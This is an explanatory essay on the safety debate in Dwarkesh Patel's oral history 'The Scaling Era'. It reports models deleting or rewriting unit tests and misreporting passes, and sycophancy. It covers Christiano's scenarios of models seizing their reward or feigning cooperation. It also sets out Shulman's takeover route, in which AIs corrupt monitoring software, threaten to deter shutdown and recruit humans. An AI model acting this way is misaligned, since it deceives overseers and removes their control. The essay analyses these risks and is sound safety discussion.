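# AI alignment and safety in The Scaling Era, Dwarkesh Patel's oral history of AI

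## What is The Scaling Era, and how does it present the safety debate?

*The Scaling Era: An Oral History of AI, 2019–2025* is a collection of interview excerpts about artificial intelligence by Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, with Gavin Leech, a machine learning researcher and the show's former head of research. Stripe Press released it digitally on 25 March 2025 and in hardback that October. It features about twenty people, most of whom build large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), run the companies that build them, or study what such systems could do to the world. Each of the eight chapters covers one theme. The fourth is about safety, meaning whether increasingly capable AI systems will do what people want and what follows if they don't.

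Patel launched the podcast in 2020, while studying computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. He called it The Lunar Society, after an eighteenth-century club of industrialists and natural philosophers in Birmingham. Many of his early guests were academics and authors, but over time he turned more and more to AI. According to *Between Hype and History*, a spring 2026 review essay in American Affairs, he had published conversations with Ilya Sutskever and Eliezer Yudkowsky within months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Sutskever is a cofounder of OpenAI, and Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is one of the most pessimistic writers on the dangers of AI.

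### The vocabulary of the debate

"Scaling" in the title means improving AI models by increasing their size, their training data and the computing power used to train them. In Bankless' *Dwarkesh Patel*, a 2025 podcast episode about the book, Patel said that, by some estimates, developers have multiplied the computing power behind the leading system by about four every year for a decade. A model's error at guessing the next piece of text falls very regularly as these inputs grow. Patel said he had asked many researchers why, and his own answer was "I don't think we understand". This gap in understanding matters for safety because a company can forecast how well its next model will predict text while having little idea how the model does it or what else it has learned.

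Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text written mostly by people. A pretrained model can continue a vicious document as easily as a kind one. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model towards answers that human raters prefer. Arena's review, *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence*, explains the relation between the two stages through a popular internet joke, in which the language model is a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft, and RLHF is a smiley-face mask on top of it. The joke implies that RLHF changes what a model says far more than what it is, and much of the safety debate depends on whether that is true.

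Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. A system is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. Neither term refers to competence. A model that tries to repair a program and fails is simply weak, while one that rewrites the program's tests to hide the fault may be very capable but has done something nobody wanted. Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is computing from its internal workings, which might let someone look behind the mask in the joke.

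### How the interviews become chapters

Patel spends one to two weeks reading a guest's work before he records, he explained in *AMA*, the podcast episode he released on the day of the digital launch. The conversations run for hours, and a few last more than seven. The published episode is not always the original recording. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist known for an early and influential case for scaling, did not want his audio or video published, so the public version of their August 2024 conversation is a re-enactment, as Branwen notes in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*.

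Patel and Leech cut these conversations into short exchanges and sorted them by question, so that several guests address each point in turn. Each chapter opens with an editorial introduction for readers without a technical background, followed by about a dozen excerpts laid out like a screenplay. They edited the speech lightly, and many sentences still run on, break off and restart. Definitions and commentary appear in the wide margins, with footnotes below. A primer on machine learning precedes the first chapter, and a glossary and some reprinted essays follow the last. One of the essays is "The Bitter Lesson", in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in 2019 that adding computing power beats building human insight into a system. The blogger saahityaedams (2025), in *The Scaling Era Book Review*, estimated that the references and glossary make up about half of the Kindle edition.

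The book also contains two interviews that Patel had not released before. One is with Ajeya Cotra, a research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The publisher's description of *The Scaling Era* and Patel's own statement on launch day both name Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, as the other interviewee. However, Leech (2025), on the book's Goodreads page, names John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI.

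The chapter titles in *The Scaling Era* also differ between sources. The published chapters are Scaling, Evals (tests of what models can do), Internals, Safety, Inputs, Impact, Explosion and Timelines, but an early listing by the bookseller Better Read gives chapter 4 the title "Alignment". The sales copy also exists in two versions. The one in the Stafforini online bibliography includes a question about AI systems that directly concerns the subject of that chapter, "Will we be able to make them share our goals". The corresponding question on Stripe Press's page is what the world will look like with billions of AIs as smart as humans or smarter.

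The scaling chapter arranges separate interviews as if the speakers were in a seminar together. According to the page numbers in American Affairs, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers why scaling works on page 23 and admits that "we still don't know". Kaplan offers a complementary view on page 24. By page 26 Sutskever is discussing whether skill at predicting text will turn into genuine reasoning, and on page 27 Carl Shulman, a researcher who advises Open Philanthropy, asks what biological evolution implies about the limits of intelligence. Patel said on launch day that reading the result had shown even him how their ideas connected.

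This arrangement makes a safety argument easier to follow, because a worry about misalignment and a reply to it can appear a page apart. A podcast listener would have had to sit through two long interviews, possibly a year or more apart, and remember the first. But the reply is partly an effect of the editing, since the second speaker never heard the first. If he doesn't address the strongest point, he hasn't conceded it, because perhaps nobody put it to him. Short excerpts also tend to lose the assumptions that a guest spent the previous hour explaining.

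Patel is the only person present in every exchange, so his questions do much to connect them. Arena's reviewer quotes one in which he asked Shulman whether people could disrupt rogue AIs by using their leverage over the supply chains those AIs would at first rely on. The existence of rogue AIs is a premise of the question. That makes sense when asking someone who has already argued for the premise, but a reader who doubts it has to find the argument elsewhere in the book.

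It is also easy to lose track of when each guest spoke. Yudkowsky's interview came out a few months after ChatGPT, and Branwen's dates from August 2024, so a remark about what present models can do refers to quite different models depending on the speaker. The excerpts stop in November 2024, despite the "2025" in the subtitle, so the book largely misses the next change in method. When Patel spoke to Bankless in 2025, he described developers adding reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which rewards a model for results that a program can mark right or wrong, such as solved maths problems or code that passes its tests. Guests who spoke in 2023 and for most of 2024 had in mind models whose behaviour came mainly from pretraining and RLHF, and they made their remarks about the mask before this third kind of training became central. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*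 (2025) records Sutskever, one of those guests, telling Patel that the age of scaling ran from about 2020 to 2025 and that another age of research would follow.

Patel and Leech mostly decline to say who is right. Readers can compare the guests' views directly only in the last chapter, where Patel asks everyone when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at all tasks) will arrive. The answers range from 2025 to 2040, and some guests refuse to give one. Even this comparison is limited because, according to a footnote to the chapter's title, each interviewee defines AGI differently. The safety chapter has no question that everyone answers, so readers cannot count how many of the twenty guests expect misalignment, or tell whether two who disagree about the danger have the same kind of system in mind.

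### Who speaks, and who does not

Because the book reaches no verdict, it depends heavily on whom Patel interviewed, and he never set out to choose a representative group. He said in *AMA* that he chooses guests by asking whether he wants to spend up to two weeks on their work, and that he turns down influential people more often than not. He has never worked for an AI company, which the American Affairs reviewer counts in his favour because he has no employer's line to follow, but he is close to people who do. His co-hosts on launch day were Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers who are his friends and also appear in the book. He was bantering and being generous, but he described a small circle when he told them that the podcast's output came from them and a couple of other people feeding him ideas.

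The same reviewer calls the book "a community talking to itself" and finds great value in it on those terms. The book does not include two prominent critics of scaling, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, regards large language models as a dead end, and Marcus has long argued that scaling will run into fundamental limits. The main dissenter in the book is François Chollet, who created the puzzle test ARC-AGI and questions whether current models show true intelligence.

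This leaves a gap in the safety debate. The guests differ over alignment, with some content with current safety methods and others convinced that companies are building systems they cannot reliably control. But nearly all of that disagreement is among people who expect very powerful AI fairly soon. Someone who thinks language models are a dead end has a different reason for calm, which is that such systems will never be capable enough to be dangerous. The two best-known holders of roughly that view are not in the book to argue for it. Patel has since interviewed Sutton and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, both more cautious about scaling. The reviewer doubts that they fill the gap, because they dispute how fast and how far AI will transform the world but still expect it to matter enormously.

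The book's other omission is policy. The American Affairs reviewer found no debate about export controls on chips, which Patel has supported in other writing, or about whether federal law should override state AI laws. Guests do discuss how AI might shift power between countries, and Arena's reviewer thinks Patel's questions are at their best when they deal with international conflict. But the book has very little on what a legislature could do about an unsafe model. This narrows the safety debate, because mandatory outside testing or a pause in development would be responses to misalignment that would not depend on a technical solution.

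Ordinary readers have mostly liked the book, and about three quarters of its roughly 300 Goodreads ratings are four or five stars. Their complaints are mostly the same as those in the professional reviews. One reader found the talk of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over people against their will, "a little outlandish". Another wished the book had included a sceptic and heard subtle marketing in the interviews, and a third was surprised at how often people from Open Philanthropy spoke compared with research scientists. Mindaugas Mozūras, who thought the book tilted towards hype, checked its claim that language models complete 50 percent of code characters at Google. Google's own wording also mentions that engineers accepted 37 percent of suggestions, and Mozūras thought the book had misrepresented the statistic. Leech replied that Google's sentence is unclear and that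 its graph supports the book's reading.

Leech also quotes press reviews in his note. He includes the New Yorker's praise for Patel's detailed questions to researchers, and the Wall Street Journal's objection that measuring brains in bits and operations per second will "create a false hope of comparison" with computers. He also quotes the AI Policy Bulletin's complaint that the book does not define its terms, and answers that it has 140 definitions and that the same reviewer praised its glossary. He is plainly right on that point, though several Goodreads readers found the text difficult even with the definitions beside it.

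His broader defence is that the book claims less than its critics suppose. He calls the words "oral history" in the title "an admission of fragility and modesty". In a line from the book that saahityaedams quotes, Patel says its purpose is to convey how this period feels from the inside, while it is still going on. Arena's reviewer admits to some frustration with the lack of answers, but decides that leaving the contradictions unresolved makes for an honest portrait of uncertainty. This defends the missing verdict well but the guest list less well, because the honesty of the portrait also depends on how its twenty people were chosen.

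Leech has also said that one purpose of the book was to suggest largely taking the AI companies at their word. He said this in Pathways to Progress' *What a Single AI Benchmark Result Actually Costs*, a discussion with a reading group in February 2026. He was answering a question about profits, and he was referring to the companies' stated goal of building a system that improves itself and goes on to solve almost every other problem. In the same session he warned against deferring to the heads of these companies, who have strong incentives and have been wrong before. Readers can follow both pieces of advice by believing the companies about what they are trying to build and checking what they claim to have achieved. For that check, he recommends asking whether software can reliably mark the result right or wrong. It can for mathematical proofs and, less perfectly, for code. No program can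 yet mark whether a model has the goals its developers intended, so by Leech's standard a guest's confidence about alignment, whether hopeful or despairing, deserves more suspicion than the same guest's forecast of a coding score.

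## Do the guests expect scaled AI systems to share human goals?

Without such a test, Patel's guests argue about a model's goals mostly from analogy and from what training rewards. They disagree less than their tone suggests. Amodei, who runs a company that builds these models, says about as clearly as Yudkowsky that scale alone will not give a model good values. They differ over how far a trained model's goals are likely to be from human goals, and whether developers can notice and correct the error in time.

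### The evolution analogy

Patel interviewed Yudkowsky in 2023, the day after Time magazine published his call for a moratorium on further training runs. Yudkowsky's case begins with natural selection, the process that produced human intelligence. It favoured a single quantity, inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies of its genes that an organism leaves through its own offspring and its relatives. Ancestors who wanted sex, food, status and children left more copies, so people ended up wanting those things. Hardly anyone wants to maximise copies of their genes, and contraception lets people satisfy some of their wants without passing on their genes.

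Training a neural network also selects for a high score. Yudkowsky infers that a model will acquire whatever drives correlated with a high score in training, and that these drives will no longer lead to high-scoring behavior once the model faces choices that training never covered. A more intelligent model diverges further because it finds more such choices.

Patel agreed that there had been some drift but thought it was small, since most people still want children and have them. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine that parents could have healthier and slightly cleverer children by letting someone replace the children's DNA with a different molecule carrying rewritten information. He thought many would accept. Patel said he would too, but he doubted that most people would and preferred to go by how people have behaved so far. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had made them the offer yet, and compared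 Patel's reasoning to concluding, in 2023, that calendars would never show 2024.

Patel also pointed out that developers, unlike evolution, can watch what they are breeding, and if a model shows signs of seeking power, they can train the tendency away before the model learns to hide it. Yudkowsky replied that this works better when the things you breed are stupider than you and stay in the environment where you bred them.

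The human case shows that selecting for one thing can produce minds that want another. It is much weaker evidence of how far apart the two will be, and Yudkowsky's argument requires them to be very far apart. He thinks that a capable enough system could best satisfy almost any strange drive in a world without people. Even a system that only wanted to predict text, he argues, would prefer very predictable text, which people don't write. Patel objected that there is a difference between being wary and having no hope. Yudkowsky's assumption of such a large gap is the weakest step in his argument, because it treats the goals that come out of training as almost a random draw from an enormous range.

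Christiano, who led OpenAI's language model alignment team and the invention of RLHF, uses the evolution analogy more loosely. He told Patel in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023) that there are two analogies. Evolution could correspond to a training run, with human beings as the finished model, or to an engineer who designs a learning method that each person then runs over a lifetime. He relies on both but thinks neither is very good.

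Cotra explained the mismatch to Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours in March 2023. Evolution selects a fairly small genome, the genome shapes a brain, and the brain then does its own learning, whereas machine learning adjusts the "brain" directly. She leaned towards the comparison with evolution, but said recent progress had pushed her somewhat towards the one with human learning. She and Christiano were mainly discussing how efficiently machines learn, but their point also matters for values. If training is more like an upbringing than like natural selection, contraception is the wrong precedent, and the better one is children, who often take on the values they grow up with.

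### What a model takes from human text

Patel's main objection to Yudkowsky was that pretraining should give a language model something like a human psychology, because predicting what people write requires simulating the thoughts and emotions behind it. Sutskever supported this premise about prediction in his own 2023 interview. He told Patel that predicting the next word well means understanding the reality that produced it, including people's thoughts, feelings and ideas.

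Yudkowsky accepts that a model learns a great deal about people but denies that it becomes like them. He argues that an actress who plays Buffy the Vampire Slayer does not turn into Buffy, and that a language model has to play everyone on the internet, switching parts as soon as it identifies who is speaking. Patel suggests that a model might end up with something like the average of human motives. Yudkowsky replies that being an average chess player is very different from being able to predict every player in a database.

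Patel preferred the comparison with a child, arguing that one raised to be nice will probably become nice rather than keep up an act for twenty years. Yudkowsky's parents had tried to raise him as an Orthodox Jew, but he had learned to give the expected answers without believing them. Patel noted that most children do keep their parents' religion. Yudkowsky said this is because the religions that survive are the ones that suit human minds, and that far more children would abandon a religion introduced by aliens.

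Patel and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what training tends to favour. Patel thought that a model with a separate self hidden behind its outward behaviour would be more complicated than one that was what it appeared to be, and that training would tend to remove the hidden self. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection has a much stronger bias towards simplicity than training does, because so little information can enter the genome in each generation, and it still produced people with warped versions of useful drives.

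Yudkowsky argues that a model which accurately predicts a clever person must be able to reason at least as well as that person, including about how to change the world. He doubts that the model will use all this ability only for imitation. He suspects that at some level of intelligence, the system behind the characters will become coherent in a new way. He admitted that the logic was not airtight, and he didn't explain how predicting people's plans would lead a model to have plans of its own. When Patel asked whether human text at least improved the odds, Yudkowsky said it might make alignment ten times more likely, but starting from almost zero.

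Amodei has a simpler reason to doubt that training on human text will make AI systems share human goals. In Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), he said that a pretrained model's task is "facts not values". The model learns what tends to follow from what, but the prediction task doesn't determine what it should value. On this account, Patel is right that human values are somewhere in the model, since it must be able to reproduce them, but his argument doesn't show that those values will govern what the model does.

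### Alignment as something to measure

Patel asked Sutskever whether alignment would ever have a mathematical definition. Sutskever thought it unlikely and instead expected several definitions, covering how a model behaves in ordinary tests, how it behaves when someone tries to make it fail, and how it works inside. He thought developers would need more confidence to release more capable models, and he wanted alignment to improve faster than ability.

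Sutskever was fairly content with the methods for models of that time. He warned about models smarter than people, which would be "capable of misrepresenting their intentions". Such a model would undermine much of his plan, because it could work out what the testers hoped to see and show it to them. If each of three checks misses one misaligned model in ten, and the misses are independent, only one in a thousand gets past all three. If the same models get past every check, one in ten still gets through. Sutskever's plan therefore depends on the checks failing for different reasons. In 2023 he called the understanding of models' internal workings rudimentary.

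Amodei thought people were wrong to treat alignment as a great mathematical problem that someone will one day solve. He was frightened because he expected models to eventually become powerful enough that nobody could stop one that tried to destroy humanity, and because developers are bad at controlling the models they already have. His example was Sydney, the personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot and threatened users. He did not find the abstract arguments about evolution, or about the goals that all intelligent systems supposedly converge on, compelling, and he didn't think they were needed to justify his fear.

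He therefore rejected both alignment by default and doom by default. He said developers with roughly the same knowledge might get Sydney or Claude, Anthropic's model, depending on details they do not fully understand. He compared progress to juggling, saying that he could keep three balls in the air but not five, and that the only way to improve is to practise.

The trouble with this comparison is that a juggler does little harm by dropping the balls. Amodei himself likened very powerful models to giants who could break everything by moving their arms at random. He hoped that two or three years of work would remove many of the ways things could go wrong. His method makes sense while failures are small and visible, but it helps less if people can't recover from the first serious one. Carl Shulman discusses in detail in his interview how a model could do that much damage.

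Patel asked Amodei how likely it was that alignment would be easy, hard but within a large company's reach, or practically impossible. Amodei declined to give numbers, saying that all three were likely enough to take seriously and that he cared more about what evidence would change the probabilities.

### Training that rewards seeming good

RLHF raters can reward only what they notice, so an answer that merely looks good can earn the same score as one that is good. Christiano described two ways this could lead to disaster.

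In one, the model learns to pursue reward itself. Developers train it in many different situations, and it learns what works in all of them, which is to work out which action will score highly and then take it. For most of training, that means doing as people ask. After deployment, the highest-scoring action might be to seize control of the scoring or to intimidate the people who run it. Christiano thought GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was near the level at which researchers could produce weak examples of this with some coaxing.

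In the other scenario, the model has a goal that may have nothing to do with reward. It behaves well while it knows it is in training, because that serves its goal, and stops when it realises that training is over. Christiano expected this behaviour to appear somewhat later, but he still would not put the chance of it below one in a thousand for GPT-5.

A reward-seeking model should cheat whenever that would increase its reward, including during training, so developers have a chance of catching it early, but a model that is only pretending to cooperate could have no record of misbehavior. In all of Christiano's most worrying cases, a model does something people would object to and understands that they would stop it if they knew.

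That understanding is part of what Cotra calls situational awareness. In 80,000 Hours' highlights from her interview, she describes a model that knows what it is, which company is training it and which behaviours the trainers like. She stresses that situational awareness is a kind of knowledge. It doesn't imply a hostile motive, and a helpful model would need much of it too.

Cotra's 2021 essay *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* compares humanity's position to that of an eight-year-old who inherits an enormous company and has to hire an adult to run it. The candidates are saints, who want to help, sycophants, who want to please the child in the short term, and schemers, who want the company for themselves. All of them can do well in a job interview. The comparison shows why developers can't tell from good test results which kind of model they have. It doesn't show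 which kind training tends to produce, because a model's motives develop during training, while job candidates arrive with theirs already formed. Patel's point about simplicity still has some force here, since playing a part for years may be harder to learn than being sincere. In the same interview, Cotra said her estimate of the risk of extinction had fallen from its peak, partly because alignment researchers had more useful options than she had appreciated.

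### The deleted tests

When Patel talked to Bankless about the book in July 2025, he still thought that chatbots had fairly good values. They give sensible advice in a crisis, and he said people should notice this and be glad. He also complained that some alarming experiments amount to telling a model to act like a bad person and then marvelling when it does. But he was worried about his own argument from human text, because developers were devoting a growing share of computing power to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

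His example was a coding model asked to make a program pass its unit tests, small automatic checks that each part of the code works. Sometimes Claude or Google's Gemini would instead delete the tests or rewrite them to always pass. Patel attributed this to a badly designed training exercise in which a model had tried it and got away with it.

Training could easily teach a model to cheat without anyone intending it. Suppose a model attempts a hard coding problem a hundred times, repairing the code properly once and tampering with the tests three times. The marking program registers four passes and rewards them all. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in those attempts, so it strengthens the tampering more than the repair. On harder problems, honest successes are rarer, so a larger share of the reward goes to cheating. If the model then reports that all the tests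 passed, training does not penalize the misleading report either.

Much human writing conveys some sense of how decent people behave, and the raters in RLHF add their own preferences. Training in which a program marks the answers adds neither, and Patel expects it to dilute what the model learned from people as it makes up more of the model's training. He also expects supervision to get harder as models take on mathematics and code that very few people can evaluate.

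Human approval has a similar flaw. Patel mentioned a ChatGPT model that OpenAI had to withdraw because it flattered people. In a trial of two versions, users had preferred the more flattering one.

The deleted tests are a small, real example of the reward-seeking Christiano describes. Patel goes further and says that a model trained this way will have a drive to lie. But a habit of tampering with tests might be confined to coding, where developers can remove it by protecting the test files and penalising the tampering. Cheating also isn't especially alien, since a tired programmer might do the same. The danger depends on whether the model has learned only to tamper with tests or has learned more generally that only the score matters.

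### What has happened since

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the evolution argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In one of their examples, people evolved a taste for sweetness because sugar supplies energy, then invented sucralose, a sweetener that supplies practically none. This would have been hard to predict from the original selection pressure, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the goals of a trained AI to be at least as hard to foresee.

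The philosopher William MacAskill replied in a short review that year that evolution was not trying to produce creatures that would go on maximising their genes in unfamiliar surroundings. AI developers are trying to get good behaviour in unfamiliar surroundings, and they can test for it and retrain. This is a stronger version of Patel's earlier point about watching what you breed. It refutes the claim that misalignment follows from the analogy alone, but it does not answer Yudkowsky's reply that such supervision gets worse as the system becomes cleverer than its supervisors.

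When Sutskever returned to the podcast in November 2025, he had left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*. He suggested that many alignment worries may be instances of one problem, which is that models generalise much less reliably than people. He also found it mysterious that evolution gave people high-level social desires, such as wanting others to think well of them. This counts against Yudkowsky's view, because it means that a blind process can sometimes instil quite complicated values.

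In 2023 Sutskever mostly described how to check a model, but he later proposed aiming for an AI that robustly cares about all sentient life. He thought this might be easier to achieve than care for humans alone, because the AI would itself be sentient. Patel objected that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, so humans would be only a small part of what such a system cared about. Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion.

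Ordinary good behaviour will not settle these disputes, because Yudkowsky expects a misaligned system to pass its tests while it is still too weak to do serious harm. Amodei noted that the most worried people all predict this. Teaching a model good conduct in one kind of situation and then testing it in a very different kind is more informative. The good conduct should carry over if models absorb something like a character from human text, but it should fail in situations unlike the training if they pick up only what went along with reward, as the evolution analogy implies. Amodei also said he would be much more pessimistic if looking inside a model showed that training moves problems around instead of removing them.

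Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment of the first kind in "Teaching Claude Why" (May 2026), using older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested how it behaved when it faced fictional dilemmas of its own. Its misbehaviour on that test fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's test scores but not its results on separate audits.

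That last result is close to what Christiano and Cotra feared, since the model improved on the test without improving more generally. But the useful material in the other experiments was advice, explanation and stories, much like the human text Patel had placed his hope in. The findings fit Amodei's view best, because the outcome depended on details of the training that few people would have predicted. They do not cover the case that worries Yudkowsky most, a model smarter than the people testing it.

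## How do the guests think a misaligned AI could gain power, and what could stop it?

A misaligned model that fools its testers still runs on somebody else's computers, but it could gain power over people, and of Patel's guests, Carl Shulman gave the most detailed account of how. In his two interviews of June 2023, he described a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research, the resulting systems multiply, and they gain control of the computers, institutions and factories that people might use to stop them.

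*The Scaling Era* spreads this argument over several chapters. "Safety" comes two chapters before "Impact" and three before "Explosion", which is about AI that improves AI. Shulman began with the explosion because it explains why the systems would be strong enough to take over and why people would have so little time to notice. Someone who reads the book in order learns about misalignment well before learning why it is urgent. Conflict between states, which gives people a motive to hurry, also comes late, in what Arena describes as two of the final chapters. This order makes it easy to think of misalignment as a fault that a company can take its time to repair.

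### How AI research could speed itself up

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman told Patel that the computing power a dollar buys rose a millionfold over a period in which the workforce behind that progress grew 18-fold. That is about twenty doublings of computing power and just over four of the workforce, or between four and five doublings of computing power for each doubling of the workforce. If AI could do the researchers' jobs, each doubling of computing power would also double the number of researchers, which is far more growth than the next doubling requires.

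Shulman expected software to lead, because a better algorithm works at once on every chip a company already owns, while a better chip design only improves chips made afterwards. At the time, software progress was doubling the effective computing power of AI about every eight months. He guessed that each doubling takes 25 to 35 percent more work than the one before. If the figure is 30 percent and AI does all the work, each doubling provides twice the labour, but the next one needs only 1.3 times the work and so takes 65 percent as long. The first doubling would take eight months, the second 5.2 and the third 3.4. Ten doublings would take less than two years, against nearly seven at a steady pace. This calculation leaves out the computing power that experiments use, and Shulman expected progress to slow again as software approached its limits.

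The process could start well before AI matches people at everything. Shulman sets the threshold at the point where AI contributes about as much to progress as human researchers do. He thought that by the time AI does match people, factories would be making tens of millions of advanced chips a year, each able to do the work of dozens of researchers. That would add the equivalent of hundreds of millions of researchers to a field of tens of thousands.

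He thought this workforce could start before good robots were available, because people with phones and headsets could do the physical work while AI told them what to do. He estimated that if the car industry switched to making robots and kept producing the same weight of machinery, it could make about a billion human-sized robots a year. Robots would then build more robots, and their number might double every few months.

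### From servers to physical power

Shulman thinks people could lose control early and not realise it. He told Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* that the tools for supervising AI, including the program that trains a model and the monitors that limit what it can do, are software. AI systems that help to write this software could corrupt it. Their supervisors would keep getting reassuring reports and would build more data centres, factories and perhaps an automated army. People might notice the takeover only when they gave that army an order and it did not obey.

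Patel asked why people would allow anyone to build such an army. Shulman blamed distrust between the major powers, since a country that stayed out of the expansion would be helpless against one that had gone through it.

Some AIs might act sooner, to avoid being discovered or replaced by a newer model with other goals. They would be weaker then and would need human help. Shulman suggested that they could pay people with stolen money, deter a shutdown by threatening mass destruction, and offer technology to governments that had fallen behind. He cited the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire as a precedent, because disaffected local groups made up most of the attacking forces. Patel hoped that no government would be stupid enough to accept such a bargain. Shulman replied that each government would have to worry that another might accept.

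Patel also raised an objection he expected from Yudkowsky, that nobody can describe in advance how a much stronger chess player will beat them. Shulman answered that if an event is quite likely, it shouldn't be very hard to sketch some ways it could happen. That is a fair standard, and he meets it, but the number of routes can mislead because almost all of them assume that many AI systems want to take over, that they can coordinate, and that their supervisors fail to notice in time. If one of these assumptions is wrong, most of the routes fail.

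Shulman put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at "one in four or one in five", depending on the day. The estimate excludes futures in which people willingly accept AIs as members of society. In the 2000s he might have said 10 percent, partly because he expected more time to prepare.

Patel was surprised that Shulman wasn't more pessimistic. Shulman replied that developers can set up situations where a model seems able to get away with cheating, and train it not to cheat when it tries. Conspiring AIs would also have to do excellent work wherever people might check it, even if the task was to plan how to suppress a robot rebellion. And people might get useful alignment research out of systems they don't fully trust.

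Shulman had told Patel in the earlier interview that a thousand random checks could influence billions of copies of a model, because training on the results changes the whole next generation. That many checks will probably include some misbehaviour if it is fairly common. If one piece of code in a thousand contains sabotage, the chance of checking at least one bad piece is 63 percent. If the rate is one in a million, the chance is about 0.1 percent. A takeover might need only a few well-chosen acts, so random checks give least protection against the behaviour he fears most. The person checking also has to recognise the sabotage.

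### Could people cut off the supplies?

In a passage from the book that Arena quotes, Patel asks Shulman whether leverage over supply chains would make it easy to disrupt rogue AIs. Shulman said in the interview that this leverage would help little if the takeover was hidden, because the supply chains would already be building what the AIs needed, with everyone's approval. If the AIs revealed themselves early, he said, their dependence on large data centres would be a real weakness, since those are easy to find.

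Patel suggested that a huge model could not hide on somebody's gaming computer. Shulman partly agreed. An 80-terabyte model, for example, would need 500 to 1,000 of the leading chips of 2023 to hold it in memory, but he said AIs could pack many of its abilities into smaller models. He thought a centralised supply chain was most useful beforehand, when governments could use it to restrict reckless development.

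Shulman is right that people can't use a switch if they don't know they need it. But he underrates the time that the AIs' dependence gives people. As long as hidden AIs rely on human factories and power stations, they have to keep doing good work for people, and the longer that lasts, the more chances people have to catch them. How much this protects people depends heavily on how soon robots could replace the human supply chain. If that would take decades rather than months, people are much safer than Shulman's account implies.

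Humans would face a difficulty too, because control of these supplies is split among companies and governments. They would have to agree to give up something very profitable, perhaps on ambiguous evidence, and some might suspect a rival's trick. Regulating in advance requires much of the same cooperation but leaves more time to get it.

### Speed, theft and rivalry with China

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that having two years instead of two months for some alignment tasks could make an enormous difference. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, built a political programme around the same concern. He published it in June 2024 as a series of essays, *Situational Awareness*, and discussed it with Patel the same day in the interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*.

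Aschenbrenner expected the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers to do perhaps ten years of AI research in one. Over that year, model failures would go from bad but not catastrophic to an AI escaping and starting to hack the military. The safety methods might also stop working. RLHF, for example, would fail once models wrote millions of lines of code that no rater understood. Early automated researchers might reason in readable English, but their successors could have a very different design and reason in ways nobody can read. He wanted whoever was in charge to be able to hold back for some months and put most of their computing power into alignment.

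A developer with a rival close behind would find that very hard, which is why Aschenbrenner treats theft as a safety problem. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the finished model. He said stealing secrets from AI companies was extremely easy, and cited a man who had allegedly got important code past Google's monitoring by pasting it into a notes app and exporting it as a PDF. He thought the United States could lead by about two years if it protected its secrets. If China stole them, the lead might be a few months, and neither side would feel able to slow down.

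He doubted that a treaty could fix this in a close race, because a country that broke the agreement and got three months ahead on superintelligence might win outright. He compared such a lead to having the first nuclear bomb in a world with none, which would matter far more than a few extra bombs when each side already has 10,000. He therefore wanted a coalition of democracies to get clearly ahead and then offer China a deal that included a share of the benefits.

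Aschenbrenner favoured a government-led project, with AI companies as partners or contractors, because he thought only a government could withstand another government's spies. He also trusted courts and Congress more than a company's board to restrain whoever controlled superintelligence. Patel objected that a government project would hand the technology to an institution that already has a monopoly on violence, and that nationalisation is hard to reverse. He doubted that military officials would think as carefully about alignment as researchers do. He also asked why China would wait to lose when it could invade Taiwan or attack an American data centre. Aschenbrenner accepted that danger and said the United States would probably have to threaten nuclear retaliation to protect its data centres, an option he called terrible.

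So even Aschenbrenner, the main advocate of winning the race, thinks that racing could start a war. Shulman had objected more directly a year earlier, telling Patel that when companies are within months of one another, each can reason that a competitor will take the risk anyway. He thought it extremely important for governments to prevent such a race, and he wanted the major powers to give each other credible assurances that they weren't rushing ahead. Both men want the state involved, Shulman mainly to slow everyone down and Aschenbrenner to secure a lead first.

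Nothing in Aschenbrenner's plan obliges the leader to spend its lead on safety, and his own account of OpenAI suggests that the leader might not. He told Patel that the company had publicly promised computing power for long-term safety research, used the promise to recruit people, and then failed to keep it because something else was always more urgent. A government that believed it was fighting for national survival would also have many urgent demands competing with safety research.

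Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, judged that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology and infrastructure had substantial support by May 2026. His political forecasts had mostly not come true, or the opposite had happened, as governments loosened export controls and companies made commercial deals. This is awkward for his safety argument, because AI is advancing as fast as he feared without the security he thought necessary.

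### Would bottlenecks slow it down?

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, is the guest in the book most associated with the view that economic change is slow. Aschenbrenner used the phrase "Tyler Cowen-esque take" for the view that AI will spread slowly because businesses have to change how they work before they can use it.

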